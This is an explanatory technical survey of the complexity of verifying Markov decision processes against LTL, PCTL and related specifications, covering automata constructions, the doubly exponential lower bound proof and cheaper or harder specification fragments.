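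A deterministic automaton needs a different state for each set of n-bit words it may have read. Suppose two different sets led to the same state. Some word w belongs to one set but not the other. If $ and w come next, the automaton must accept in one case and reject in the other, which is impossible from the same state. There are 2^n words and hence 2^(2^n) sets, so the automaton needs at least 2^(2^n) states.

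| n | Possible words | Sets of words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

The argument doesn't depend on the acceptance condition, so using another type of deterministic automaton doesn't avoid the blowup. Showing that verification is hard takes a separate proof, because an algorithm might not use deterministic automata.

### The product and its end components

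The next step is to combine the MDP and the deterministic automaton into a product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. When the policy picks an action, s changes with the same probabilities as in the MDP, and the letter read determines the next q. Every policy for the MDP has a counterpart in the product.

Suppose the robot's goal is a hall that leads to two rooms, A and B, and each room leads back to the hall. The robot must visit both rooms infinitely often, written G F A ∧ G F B. A two-state automaton is enough to check this. It waits for A in one state and for B in the other, switches whenever the awaited room appears, and accepts a run if it switches infinitely often. (Acceptance is attached to transitions here, but some authors attach it to states.) The model now has five states, so its product with the automaton has at most ten.

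Acceptance depends on where a run can stay forever in the product. An end component is a set of states and actions within which a policy can keep the process forever while visiting all of it. The hall and the two rooms form an end component that includes the switches, so it is accepting. The crash forms another, which has no switches. The junction belongs to no end component because both of its actions can lead away from it permanently.

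Weinhuber and colleagues recall two facts about end components that Luca de Alfaro established in his 1997 thesis. Once inside an end component, a policy can visit every state and use every action in it infinitely often with probability 1 by choosing at random among the component's actions. Conversely, under any policy, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If one of these actions had a chance of leading to a state outside the set, the run would reach that state infinitely often, so the state would belong to the set too.

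The highest probability of satisfying the formula therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, which the linear program or value iteration can compute. For the robot, this is the probability of reaching the hall, 0.968.

To find the accepting end components, an algorithm splits the product's graph into strongly connected components, which are the largest sets in which every state can reach every other. It then deletes the actions that can lead out of their component and repeats both steps until nothing changes. With a Rabin condition, it does this once for each pair (L, K), after deleting the states in L, and keeps the components that contain a state from K. This takes time polynomial in the size of the product.

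The product also yields a policy. In the hall, the best action depends on whether A or B must come next. The automaton's state records this, so the robot has to keep track of that state. A controller built this way needs as many memory modes as the automaton has states, and that number may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### The upper bound for MDPs

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis check whether an MDP satisfies a formula f with probability 1 under every policy. They build a Büchi automaton for ¬f and test whether some policy produces an accepted run with positive probability. The best general algorithm before theirs took triply exponential time.

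For this question the automaton may keep some of its freedom. It only has to be deterministic in the limit, which means that it has no choices left once it has visited an accepting state. Their construction starts with the original automaton and lets it jump, at an accepting state, into a second part whose states are pairs of sets (P, Q):

- Q contains all the states that the original automaton could have reached since the jump.
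- P contains those that it could have reached by passing through an accepting state since the last reset.
- When P has grown to equal Q, the new automaton counts one success and resets P. It accepts if this happens infinitely often.

P is a subset of Q. Each of the m original states is therefore in both sets, in Q alone or in neither, so there are at most 3^m pairs. This bound is a little better than Safra's 2^O(m log m), and the construction is simpler.

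The robot's betting automaton is also deterministic in the limit, since it has no choices after the first step. Its answer of 0.968 is wrong as a probability but correctly shows that the probability is positive. Automata that are deterministic in the limit can always show this, because there are only countably many finite histories after which such an automaton might jump. If the accepted runs have positive probability in total, then the runs that share some particular history and jump also have positive probability, and the automaton can bet on those.

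The total running time is |M|² · 2^(2^O(|f|)), where |M| and |f| are the sizes of the model and the formula. The model's size is squared because the search for end components may need as many rounds as the product has states, and each round takes time proportional to the product's size.

This works well for a large program with a short specification. Even a list of fifty requirements is manageable if every policy has to meet it with probability 1. A conjunction has probability 1 under every policy exactly when each of its parts does, so the fifty formulas can be checked separately, and the times add up instead of multiplying. Separate checks are not enough at other thresholds, because two requirements that each hold with probability 0.95 may hold together with probability of only 0.9. They are also not enough when the question is whether some policy meets all the requirements, even with probability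 1, because different policies may satisfy different parts. In these cases the whole list has to go into one automaton, and the running time can be doubly exponential in the list's full length.

### Why a fixed policy saves an exponential

Fixing a policy reduces the MDP to a Markov chain, for which Courcoubetis and Yannakakis do not need the automaton. They remove the temporal operators from the formula one at a time, starting with an innermost one, and refine the chain as they go.

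In the formula G (junction → F goal), for example, the innermost temporal subformula is F goal. Under "always long", the robot satisfies it with probability 1 from the goal, 0 from the crash and 0.968 from the junction. The algorithm splits the junction into copies J⁺, in which the robot will reach the goal, and J⁻, in which it won't. The process starts in J⁺ with probability 0.968 and in J⁻ with probability 0.032.

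The transitions out of each copy have the original probabilities conditioned on that copy's outcome. If p is the original probability of moving from u to v, and q_u and q_v are the probabilities that the subformula holds from u and from v, then the move from u⁺ to v⁺ has probability p · q_v / q_u. From J⁺ the robot goes to the goal with probability 0.6/0.968 = 0.62 and stays in J⁺ with probability 0.38. From J⁻ it goes to the crash with probability 0.62 and stays in J⁻ with probability 0.38. Someone who sees only "junction", "goal" and "crash" can't tell the new chain from the old one.

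Each state now determines whether F goal is true, and it is true at J⁺ and at the goal. The algorithm replaces F goal with a new label r, which leaves the formula G (junction → r). This formula is certain to hold from J⁺ and certain to fail from J⁻, so no further splitting is necessary. The original formula has probability 0.968.

Each removal at most doubles the chain, so removing k operators multiplies its size by at most 2^k. To decide only whether the probability is 1, the algorithm classifies each state's probability as 0, 1 or in between, which a graph search does in linear time. This gives the bound that is linear in the chain and singly exponential in the formula. Computing exact probabilities also requires solving linear equations, which takes time polynomial in the size of the chain.

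The polynomial-memory version never stores the final chain. When it needs a state or transition, it recomputes it from the previous, smaller chain, which is itself recomputed from the one before. The recursion is as deep as the number of operators in the formula, and it uses memory on the order of |f|³ + |f| log²|M|. Together with an earlier hardness result by Moshe Vardi, this bound shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

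The same trick fails for an MDP because the junction has no single probability of F goal, which depends on the policy's later choices. Fixing the split in advance would also let the policy base its choices on whether the state is J⁺ or J⁻, which is information about the future.

### Automata that may guess after all

We don't need to forbid every guess. The betting automaton fails because it guesses too early. If it stayed in its first state until the robot reached the goal or crashed, it would still have a choice, but it could always choose correctly.

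In the product of an MDP with a nondeterministic automaton, the policy chooses the automaton's next state along with the action. Under a 2020 definition used by Weinhuber and colleagues, the automaton is good-for-MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the highest probability of success in this product equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Deterministic automata meet this condition, as do some but not all automata that are deterministic in the limit. A good-for-MDPs automaton gives the exact probability, whereas the construction of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis determines only whether it is positive.

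The worst case remains doubly exponential, as the word comparison shows. For any set S of words, consider a process that displays the words in S and then draws the final word at random from S. The requirement holds with probability 1. From the state it has chosen when $ appears, the automaton must be able to accept every word in S and no others. Different sets therefore still need different states.

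Weinhuber and colleagues call the practical advantage of good-for-MDPs constructions over deterministic automata "enormous" and write that all state-of-the-art systems use them.

### How small the automata get

Finding the smallest good-for-MDPs automaton is PSPACE-hard, so Weinhuber and colleagues instead shrink the automaton in polynomial time, without guaranteeing the smallest result. They first add the automaton's choices to the letters it reads, which makes it deterministic. Next they swap acceptance and rejection, because a fast minimisation algorithm exists for the swapped kind of automaton. The minimised automaton may have choices again. After swapping back, they resolve these choices at random, so the policy no longer has to make them. They prove that each run then succeeds with probability 1 if it should succeed and 0 if it should not.

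They tried the reduction on formulas from more than eight sources in verification, planning and reinforcement learning. The starting automata came from Owl, a well-optimised translation library, and from the "slim" construction, which they programmed themselves. The table gives the number of states before and after the reduction.

| Requirement | Owl | Slim |
|---|---|---|
| Each message leads to an acknowledgement that arrives within 8 steps of being sent | 261 → 21 | 1,277 → 146 |
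| Six nested "until" operators | 433 → 249 | 1,425 → 753 |
| At least one of 6 signals keeps changing | 25 → 14 | 129 → 66 |
| Infinitely often, b comes exactly 8 steps after a | 256 → 256 | 257 → 130 |
| Eight nested goals and a recurring 8-step pattern | 137 → 138 | 138 → 59 |

The automata built by slim shrink more reliably, partly because they start out less optimised. Owl's automata shrink by as much as a factor of twelve, but some don't shrink at all. (The extra state in the last row is a dead end that Owl leaves out and the reduction adds.) The reduction can also take longer than building the automaton. For the nested "until" operators, slim took 12 seconds to build its automaton, and the reduction took another 163.

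These figures are for the automata alone. The product multiplies the sizes of the model and the automaton, so a model with a million states could produce over a billion pairs with the 1,277-state automaton and 21 million with the 21-state one. Many pairs may be unreachable, though, so the actual saving depends on the model.

Weinhuber and colleagues remove an exponential for one common type of formula, G F φ ("infinitely often φ"), where φ is a co-safety property, meaning that whenever φ holds, a finite part of the run is enough to establish it. An example of φ is "a now, and b exactly n steps later". For this φ, a deterministic automaton for G F φ needs 2^n states because it must record at which of the last n steps a occurred.

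The new construction needs n + 1 states. It guesses that b will hold n steps after the current a, counts n steps and checks. If b does not hold, it returns to the start. A wrong guess does not rule out acceptance, because the formula requires φ to hold infinitely often and the automaton can always guess again.

In general, a nondeterministic automaton that recognises φ on finite words has at most 2^O(|φ|) states. The construction lets this automaton return to the start from every state and counts a success whenever it would have accepted. The result is singly exponential, whereas earlier constructions normally produced a deterministic automaton, which can be doubly exponential. For n = 10, the new automaton has 11 states and took 0.09 seconds to build, while the automaton produced by Owl has 1,024 states after reduction and took nearly 24 seconds.

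Even comparing words takes fewer states in this form. Suppose the process runs in rounds, each with its own series of words, its own $ and its own final word. The property "in infinitely many rounds, the final word has appeared before" fits the pattern, because the automaton can guess one word per round and be wrong in most rounds. The property "in every round, the final word has appeared before" doesn't fit, because a single wrong guess would make the run fail, so the automaton again needs a state for every set of words.

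## How is it proved that no algorithm avoids the double exponential?

The word comparison shows only that some deterministic automata must be huge. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed in 1995 that every algorithm, whether or not it builds such an automaton, needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Before their work, the best known lower bound was EXPTIME-hardness.

The proof is a reduction that translates any computation that takes doubly exponential time into a small MDP and a short LTL formula. Some policy satisfies the formula with positive probability exactly when the computation accepts its input.

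### A computation as a game

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works on a tape divided into cells. At each step, its internal state and the symbol it reads in the cell under its head determine what it writes there, which way the head moves and which state comes next. A configuration consists of the contents of all cells, the position of the head and the state at a given step.

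Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer introduced alternating machines, whose rules can allow several moves, in *Alternation* (1981). Every state in which the machine can still move is either existential or universal, and a computation is a game between two players. The existential player picks the moves in existential states and tries to bring the machine to an accepting state, while the universal player picks the moves in universal states and tries to prevent that. The machine accepts an input if the existential player has a winning strategy.

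Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines with S cells of memory solve the same problems as ordinary machines that run in time c^S for some constant c. With 2^n cells, that time is doubly exponential.

One direction of the proof is a routine labelling of configurations. An ordinary machine lists all configurations with S cells, of which there are only exponentially many in S. It labels the accepting ones as wins for the existential player and the rejecting ones as losses, then works backwards. An existential configuration is a win if at least one of its successors is a win, and a universal configuration is a win if all of its successors are.

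The other direction is more surprising, because an alternating machine with little memory has to simulate a long computation. Suppose an ordinary machine runs for T steps. Its history is a table with one row per step and one column per cell, which is far too large to store. The existential player claims that the accepting state appears at a particular row and column. In Chandra and colleagues' encoding, four entries in the row above determine each entry of the table. The existential player names those four, and the universal player picks one of them for the existential player to justify in the same way. This continues up to the first row, which contains the input and is easy to check. If a claimed entry is false, at least one of the four entries named to justify it is also false, so the universal player can keep picking false entries until the check at the first row fails. The alternating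 machine only has to remember a row number, a column number and a few symbols, which takes memory proportional to log T. For T = 2^(2^n), that is 2^n cells.

The reduction to MDPs uses the same idea of checking one cell that the other side picks.

### Writing out a tape that doesn't fit in the model

The reduction starts from an alternating machine that uses 2^n cells on an input of length n, and produces an MDP and a formula whose sizes are proportional to n. (For 2EXPTIME in general, the exponent can be a polynomial in n, and the sizes are then proportional to that polynomial.) An MDP of this size has too few states to store the tape, so the policy writes out each configuration cell by cell during the run, and the formula checks what it writes.

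The basic component of the model is a block with n levels of two states each, followed by a level with one state for every possible cell content. The content includes whether the head is on the cell and, if so, the machine's internal state. A pass through the first n levels gives the n-bit index of a cell, and the last level gives the cell's content. Passing through the block 2^n times writes a whole configuration.

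One round of the process simulates a complete computation:

1. The policy writes the initial configuration.
2. The policy writes the current configuration, which at first is a copy of the initial one.
3. Coin tosses pick an n-bit index, and the policy states the content of that cell.
4. A coin toss picks the machine's next move if the configuration is universal. Otherwise the policy picks it.
5. The policy writes the next configuration.
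6. Coin tosses pick another index k. The policy states the new content of cell k and the old contents of cells k − 1, k and k + 1.
7. If the new configuration is rejecting, the process enters a dead end. If it is accepting, a new round starts at step 1. Otherwise the process returns to step 2.

Chance therefore has two jobs. It makes the universal player's moves, and it picks the cells to test.

The model allows the policy to write the wrong symbols, so Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use the formula to enforce the right ones. The formula is a conjunction of rules, and the run has to satisfy all of them.

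Some of the rules make the policy number the cells correctly, from 0 to 2^n − 1. One rule per bit is enough, because a bit changes from one cell to the next exactly when all the bits after it are 1. Each of these rules has a fixed length, so n of them can enforce a count to 2^n.

Other rules compare contents. For step 3, the rule has the form

G (a cell of the current configuration begins → (D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ ∨ S)),

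where Dᵢ means that bit i of this cell's index differs from bit i of the next tested index, and S means that the two contents agree. Reading a bit of the tested index takes only a short formula. If Lᵢ marks the i-th level of the test block and "one" holds when the current bit is 1, then ¬Lᵢ U (Lᵢ ∧ one) means that bit i of the next tested index is 1. The operator G applies the comparison to all 2^n cells at once, so the rule's length grows only in proportion to n.

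The test gives the formula a fixed position to refer to, as the marker $ did in the word comparison. Without it, the formula would have to relate each cell to the cell with the same index in a later configuration, 2^n cells further on.

The remaining rules concern the machine's moves. The head moves only one cell at a time, so the old contents of cells k − 1, k and k + 1, together with the chosen move, determine the new content of cell k. The formula contains a fixed number of conditions for each rule of the machine. It also requires the run to start a new round infinitely often.

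Going from n = 2 to n = 30 adds fewer than 500 states to the model, while the tape grows from four cells to more than a billion. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) uses the formula in the same way to prove an EXPSPACE lower bound for LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs. A system that stored the configurations would also need exponentially many states there, so the formula enforces their consistency.

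### An example with four cells

Let n = 2, so the tape has cells 00, 01, 10 and 11. The symbols are a, b and a blank, and the input is ab. The machine starts in an existential state p with its head on the first cell. When it reads a in state p, it may write b, step right and enter state r, and the policy picks this move. The table shows the old configuration, the correct new one, and a false one that the policy might write instead.

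| Cell | Old | New, correct | New, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | a, head in state p | b | b |
| 01 | b | b, head in state r | b, head in state r |
| 10 | blank | blank | a |
| 11 | blank | blank | blank |

Suppose the policy writes the correct configuration and the coin tosses pick cell 01. The policy outputs the cell's new content, "b, head in state r", and then the old contents of cells 00, 01 and 10. The head was on cell 00, in state p and reading a, so after this move cell 01 should keep its symbol and receive the head in state r. The new content matches, so the run passes the test, as it would if the coin tosses had picked any of the other three cells.

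Now suppose the policy writes the false configuration, with an a in cell 10. With probability 3/4 the coin tosses pick another cell, and the error goes unnoticed. With probability 1/4 they pick cell 10, and every possible statement breaks a rule:

- If the policy states a as the new content and a blank as the old one, it breaks the rule that a cell far from the head keeps its content.
- If it states a blank as the new content, it contradicts the configuration it has just written.
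- If it states a as the old content, it contradicts the old configuration.

The formula is then false for the whole run, whatever happens later.

The test in step 3 catches a different error, in which the policy writes a correct new configuration but changes a cell when copying it in the next pass. If the coin tosses pick that cell, the policy fails the test because it cannot state a content that agrees with both versions.

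### Why occasional tests are enough

If the machine accepts its input, the policy can write every symbol correctly and follow the existential player's winning strategy. Each round then ends in an accepting configuration regardless of the coin flips, and the formula holds with probability 1.

If the machine rejects, the universal player has a winning strategy, and in each round the coin tosses may happen to follow it. If they do and the policy never writes a false symbol, the round leads to a rejecting configuration and the dead end, so the formula fails. If the policy does write a false symbol, the tosses only need to follow the strategy until the first one, and the formula fails if the next test picks the false cell.

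Let t be the largest number of steps in a computation. It is at most c^(2^n), because one can add a step counter to the tape and make the machine reject when the counter runs out. The coins follow the winning strategy for long enough with probability at least 2^(−t), and the test picks the false cell with probability 2^(−n). Courcoubetis and Yannakakis conclude that every round fails with probability at least 2^(−2t). Even for t = 16, this guarantees only about one failure in four billion rounds. But the bound holds in every round, whatever happened before, so the probability of surviving k rounds is at most

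(1 − 2^(−2t))^k,

which tends to 0 as k grows. The formula requires infinitely many rounds, so every policy satisfies it with probability 0.

*Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (Benedikt, Lenhardt and Worrell, 2013) uses a simpler version of the reduction and explains why the repetition is needed. In a single round, the coin flips might not select the branch that leads to rejection, so a policy could succeed with positive probability even though the machine rejects. One round is enough, however, if the question is whether some policy achieves probability 1, because any chance of failure rules a policy out.

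### Consequences for algorithms

In these instances, the highest probability of satisfying the formula is either 0 or 1. The problem is therefore equally hard whether the question is qualitative or uses a threshold between 0 and 1. Approximation doesn't help either, because estimating this probability with an error below 1/2 is enough to determine whether the machine accepts.

In this proof, the policy has to keep the tape in its memory. Every random choice in the model is a fair coin toss, so the difficulty doesn't come from arithmetic. By contrast, the EXPTIME-hardness proof for horizons written in binary stores a computation's memory in the digits of the probabilities.

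Some specifications require a policy with doubly exponential memory, even if the policy is not built from an automaton. Consider a machine that counts in binary on its tape up to the largest number that fits, and then accepts. The tape passes through 2^(2^n) numbers, and the policy has to copy each one. The model is in the same state each time, so the policy can tell the numbers apart only by using its own memory. A policy with fewer than 2^(2^n) memory modes makes copying errors in every round, and over infinitely many rounds a test catches one with probability 1.

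The lower bound doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, since the time hierarchy theorem separates EXPTIME from 2EXPTIME. Because the model and the formula are only a constant factor longer than the input, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis prove the sharper result that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every instance of combined size m in time 2^(2^(εm)).

The theorem gives a lower bound on time, but an algorithm that needs only exponential memory remains possible, because nobody has proved that EXPSPACE and 2EXPTIME differ.

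### Why it takes both choice and chance

Without choice, an MDP is a Markov chain, and the problem drops to PSPACE. Kiefer, Semukhin and Widdershoven (2021) recall in *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* that the problem is also in PSPACE for transition systems, which have choice but no chance.

The reduction needs both choice and randomness because the policy must write the whole configuration before the test picks a random cell to check. If the policy also chose the cell, it could write a false configuration and then select a cell that happens to be right. If every move were random, the model would be a Markov chain, whose next step depends only on its current state. A small chain could copy a long configuration only by chance, and over infinitely many rounds it would eventually make an error.

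Combining choice and chance in a model does not always make verification take doubly exponential time. In a branching process, a randomly chosen rule determines the children of each node in an infinite tree. Kiefer and colleagues prove that deciding whether all branches satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1 is in PSPACE.

One of their examples has a node X with two children, Y₁ and Y₂. Y₁ leads back to X with probability 0.7 and Y₂ with probability 0.5. Otherwise each leads to Z, where the branch stays. If we read this as an MDP, the policy picks Y₁ or Y₂ at each visit to X. The probability of returning to X k times in a row is at most 0.7^k, so the process reaches Z with probability 1. In the tree, both children exist, so each X leads to 1.2 new X's on average, and with probability 4/7 some branch never reaches Z. We can pick out that branch after seeing all the random outcomes, but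 a policy must choose each child before the outcome is drawn.

Kiefer and colleagues adapt the 1995 reduction to prove that it is again 2EXPTIME-complete to decide whether there is a positive probability that all branches satisfy the formula. Random choices now generate the configurations, and the tree branches into all 2^n test indices at once, so a single incorrect symbol makes at least one branch violate the formula.

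### Chance compared with an opponent

If an opponent picks the test cells and the universal moves, the process becomes a two-player game with an LTL objective. Deciding whether the other player can guarantee that the LTL formula holds is also 2EXPTIME-complete. The lower bound is easier to prove for games because the opponent can deliberately pick the false cell, so one round is enough.

An objective is usually easier to achieve against chance than against an opponent. Suppose the objective is F heads, meaning that a coin eventually shows heads. An opponent who chooses the side at every step can choose tails forever, but a fair coin eventually lands heads with probability 1.

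Kini and Viswanathan identify a condition under which fair random choices can replace the opponent. In every play that the opponent wins, the win must already be guaranteed after finitely many moves. Random choices match any finite sequence of the opponent's moves with positive probability, so under this condition some policy achieves probability 1 exactly when the player has a winning strategy in the original game. The coin game doesn't meet the condition, because heads could still come up after any finite number of tails. The tape game does, because a failed test or a rejecting configuration appears after finitely many steps. Benedikt and colleagues use this replacement to turn Rajeev Alur and colleagues' hardness proof for games into one for MDPs.

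| Model | Question about an LTL formula | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transition system | Does every run satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete |
| Markov chain | Does it hold with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete |
| Branching process | With probability 1, do all branches satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete |
| Branching process | With positive probability, do all branches satisfy it? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| MDP | Does it hold with probability 1 under every policy? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
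| Two-player game | Can one player force it to hold? | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A designer who replaces random events with a worst-case opponent, to avoid estimating their probabilities, therefore doesn't escape the double exponential.

### Typical instances

The hard instances use unusual formulas that number the cells of a tape, compare binary indices and check the moves of another machine. A requirement such as G (junction → F goal) does none of this, and the theorem implies nothing about how long such a requirement takes to check.

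The theorem also doesn't determine how large an instance must be before the running time becomes impractical, because that depends on the constant ε. If ε were 0.01, the bound for a model and formula of combined size 500 would be 2^32, or about four billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

The proof leaves open how hard verification is for the formulas that engineers write. That is partly an empirical question, and the evidence so far is fairly encouraging. For example, the automata that Owl built for the requirements in the earlier table had at most a few hundred states.

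## Which specifications are cheaper than full LTL, and which are harder?

Checking an MDP against an LTL formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but formulas that use only some of the operators can take much less time. Other specifications go beyond LTL by, for example, limiting a total cost, setting several thresholds for one policy, or comparing different runs. Some of these are no harder to check than LTL, while others are undecidable.

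The table runs from cheap to hard. Unless a row states otherwise, the question is whether some policy for an MDP meets the specification.

| Specification | Example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| PCTL, each threshold with its own worst policy | Under every policy, the next state is one from which the goal is likely | polynomial time |
| Equal probabilities across runs of a Markov chain | An observer learns nothing about the secret | polynomial time |
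| Two goals with a threshold each | Reach one goal with probability 0.55 and the other with 0.25 | polynomial time |
| LTL with F and "and" | Visit rooms A, B and C | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with X added | At some point a holds, and b holds exactly 8 steps later | EXPTIME-complete |
| A cost budget written in binary | Arrive within 15 hours with probability 0.9 | EXPTIME-complete |
| PCTL with thresholds 0 and 1, one policy for the whole formula | A lamp that is on always has some chance of staying on forever | EXPTIME-complete |
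| LTL with F, "and" and "or" | At some moment, every machine is running or has a repair ahead of it | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Full LTL | Every request leads to a reply | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL with k blocks of quantifiers | a holds at every second step | complete for k + 1 exponentials |
| Distribution over states | At every step, at least a tenth of the robots are charging | nobody knows whether it is decidable |
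| PCTL with any thresholds, one policy for the whole formula | The robot always keeps a 0.9 chance of getting home | undecidable |
| General conditional probabilities on a Markov chain | The environment may behave so that failure has a chance above 0.4 | undecidable |

### What each LTL operator costs

Kini and Viswanathan classify LTL formulas by the operators they contain. The fragment that is easiest to verify consists of formulas built using only F and "and", plus any combination of those formulas using "and", "or" and "not". For example, "visit rooms A, B and C, and never crash" belongs to this fragment because "never crash" can be written as ¬F crash.

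For each fragment, the next table gives the size of the deterministic automaton and the length of its longest path that repeats no state. The last two columns give the complexity of deciding whether some policy reaches a given probability threshold, which may be 1, and whether some policy achieves a positive probability.

| Operators inside | States | Longest path | Given threshold | Positive probability |
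|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, and | exponential | linear | PSPACE | NP |
| F, X, and | exponential | exponential | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |
| F, and, or | doubly exponential | exponential | EXPSPACE | NP |
| F, X, and, or | doubly exponential | exponential | EXPSPACE | EXPTIME |
| F, G, and, or | doubly exponential | doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME | NP |
| F, G, X, and, or | doubly exponential | doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME | EXPTIME |

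Path length matters because it mainly determines how much memory Kini and Viswanathan's algorithm needs. The algorithm guesses a policy and explores that policy's possible runs one after another, storing only the current path. Suppose the product of model and automaton has n states, its longest path without repetition has length d, and its probabilities have k digits. The algorithm then needs memory of order d² · (log n + k).

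For "visit rooms A, B and C", the automaton records the set of rooms visited so far. With m rooms there are 2^m possible sets, but a set can only grow, so the automaton changes state at most m times. The memory needed depends only on the logarithm of the number of sets, so the problem stays in PSPACE.

Adding X ("next") removes this advantage. To check that b holds exactly n steps after some a, the automaton records the last n steps. This record can change at every step, so the automaton can pass through exponentially many states before repeating one. The ordinary product method still solves the problem in exponential time.

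Adding "or" raises the number of states instead. Suppose that pᵢ means "machine i is running" and qᵢ means "someone repairs machine i", and consider the formula

F ((p₁ ∨ F q₁) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ∨ F qₙ)).

The formula is true if, at some moment, every machine is running or will be repaired later. At one moment, machines 1 and 2 may be waiting for repair, and at another, only machine 3. Either moment may turn out to be the one whose repairs all follow, so the automaton has to remember a set of sets of machines, and there are doubly exponentially many of these. This doesn't happen without "or". For F (p ∧ F q₁ ∧ F q₂), the first moment at which p holds is always the best choice, because any repair that follows a later such moment also follows the first.

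The automaton for the machines still moves in one direction only. At each moment, certain sets of future repairs would be enough to make the formula true. As the run continues, more sets become sufficient, and sufficient sets stay sufficient. There are 2^n sets, so a path that never repeats a state has at most exponential length, and the algorithm needs exponential memory.

With G ("always") inside the formula, a requirement can keep arising after it has been met, so a path can pass through doubly exponentially many states before it repeats one. Verification is then as hard as for full LTL.

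### Why a positive probability is easier to check

If the question is only whether some policy satisfies the formula with positive probability, G and "or" no longer make the problem harder. Kini and Viswanathan divide the subformulas that begin with F or G into those that are true throughout the run, those that are false throughout, and those whose truth value changes once and then stays the same. A certificate lists each subformula's group and the order in which the changes happen. The automaton that checks one certificate has only linearly many states.

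The number of certificates is exponential but finite, so if the satisfying runs have positive total probability, the runs that fit some single certificate do too. An algorithm can guess that certificate and check it in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. This argument fails at threshold 1 because different runs under the same policy may need different certificates.

Adding the next operator X makes the problem EXPTIME-complete. The lower bound comes from simulating alternating machines with polynomial memory, which solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. A policy can write out the successive configurations of a machine with n tape cells, and the formula can use X to compare each cell with the same cell one configuration later.

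"Until" adds the second exponential, because it lets the formula in Courcoubetis and Yannakakis's reduction check a tape with 2^n cells.

### Several goals at once

A controller may have to meet several requirements, each with its own threshold. In one example from Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, an agent chooses among three actions:

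- Action 1 reaches goal P₁ with probability 0.6 and never reaches P₂.
- Action 2 reaches P₂ with probability 0.8 and never reaches P₁.
- Action 3 reaches each goal with probability 0.5.

Suppose the agent must reach P₁ with probability 0.55 and P₂ with probability 0.25. No single action is enough, but choosing between actions 1 and 3 by a fair coin toss gives exactly these values. Randomisation never helps with a single reachability goal.

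A linear program can find such policies. Each variable is the expected number of times the policy takes a particular action in a particular state. For every state, the expected number of departures must equal the expected number of arrivals, counting the start as one arrival. The probability of reaching each goal is linear in these variables, so each threshold adds one inequality. In each state, the resulting policy picks each action with probability proportional to its variable.

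Etessami and colleagues handle LTL requirements by building a product of the model with the automata and then solving a problem of this kind. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the size of the formulas, as it is for a single formula. The resulting policies may need both memory and randomisation.

Listing all the best trade-offs between goals can be harder than finding one. For two goals, they form a curve made of straight segments, and Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states in which this curve has at least n^(c log n) corners for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Approximating the curve to within a factor of 1 + ε takes time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε.

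The number of goals also matters. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) lists the problem of reaching each of m sets of states with probability 1 as PSPACE-hard. Deciding whether a policy can visit each set infinitely often with probability 1 takes only polynomial time. Such a policy only needs to reach an end component that contains a state from every set, since it can then keep visiting all of them. A policy that has to reach each set just once may have to leave some sets behind for good, so it has to track which ones it has visited.

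### A budget with many digits

A traveller might want a plan that has a probability above 0.9 of keeping the trip within 15 hours. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies such requirements on MDPs in which each move has a cost.

Minimising the average cost takes polynomial time but can give the wrong plan. As Haase and Kiefer point out, someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus, even if the bus is faster on average.

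Suppose that the robot's short way uses 2 units of energy and its long way uses 3, and that a crash counts as going over budget. With at least 3 units, its best chance V(B) of reaching the goal within a budget of B units is

V(B) = max(0.9, 0.6 + 0.38 × V(B − 3)),

where V is 0 for budgets below 2 and V(2) = 0.9. This gives 0.9 for a budget of 4, 0.942 for 5 to 7, and 0.958 for 8. The smallest budget that gives a 0.95 chance of success is therefore 8 units. With 8 or 5 units left the robot should go long, and with 2 left it should go short.

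The calculation needs one value for each combination of state and remaining budget, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of digits in B, as it does for a horizon written in binary. Haase and Kiefer prove that deciding whether some policy keeps to a budget with a given probability is EXPTIME-complete, so the exponential growth is unavoidable. If the model has no cycles, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

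Fixing the policy makes the problem easier, but it can remain hard even on an acyclic Markov chain. Consider n fair coin tosses where heads on the i-th toss adds aᵢ to the total cost. Finding the probability that the total is at most B means counting the subsets of a₁, …, aₙ whose sum is at most B. Haase and Kiefer show that deciding whether this probability meets a given threshold is complete for PP, a class that contains NP and is closely related to #P.

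Markov chains with cycles are probably harder still. The problem remains in PSPACE, but it is at least as hard as deciding whether a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications outputs a positive number. A small circuit can produce a number with exponentially many digits, because each squaring doubles the number of digits.

### One policy for a whole PCTL formula

Ordinary PCTL checking takes polynomial time because each threshold can have its own worst policy. Suppose the robot is in the hall and can go to room A or room B. The PCTL formula

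¬P<1 [X A] ∧ ¬P<1 [X B]

holds there, because some policy is certain to go to A next and another is certain to go to B next. No single policy does both. A designer who needs one controller therefore has to solve a different problem, namely whether some policy induces a Markov chain that satisfies the whole formula.

Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera (2008) prove in *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is EXPTIME-complete if all thresholds are 0 or 1. They also study PECTL*, which replaces PCTL's single temporal operators with any property a Büchi automaton can check. Under the same restriction on thresholds, finding a policy that satisfies a PECTL* formula is 2EXPTIME-complete. Both problems can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model.

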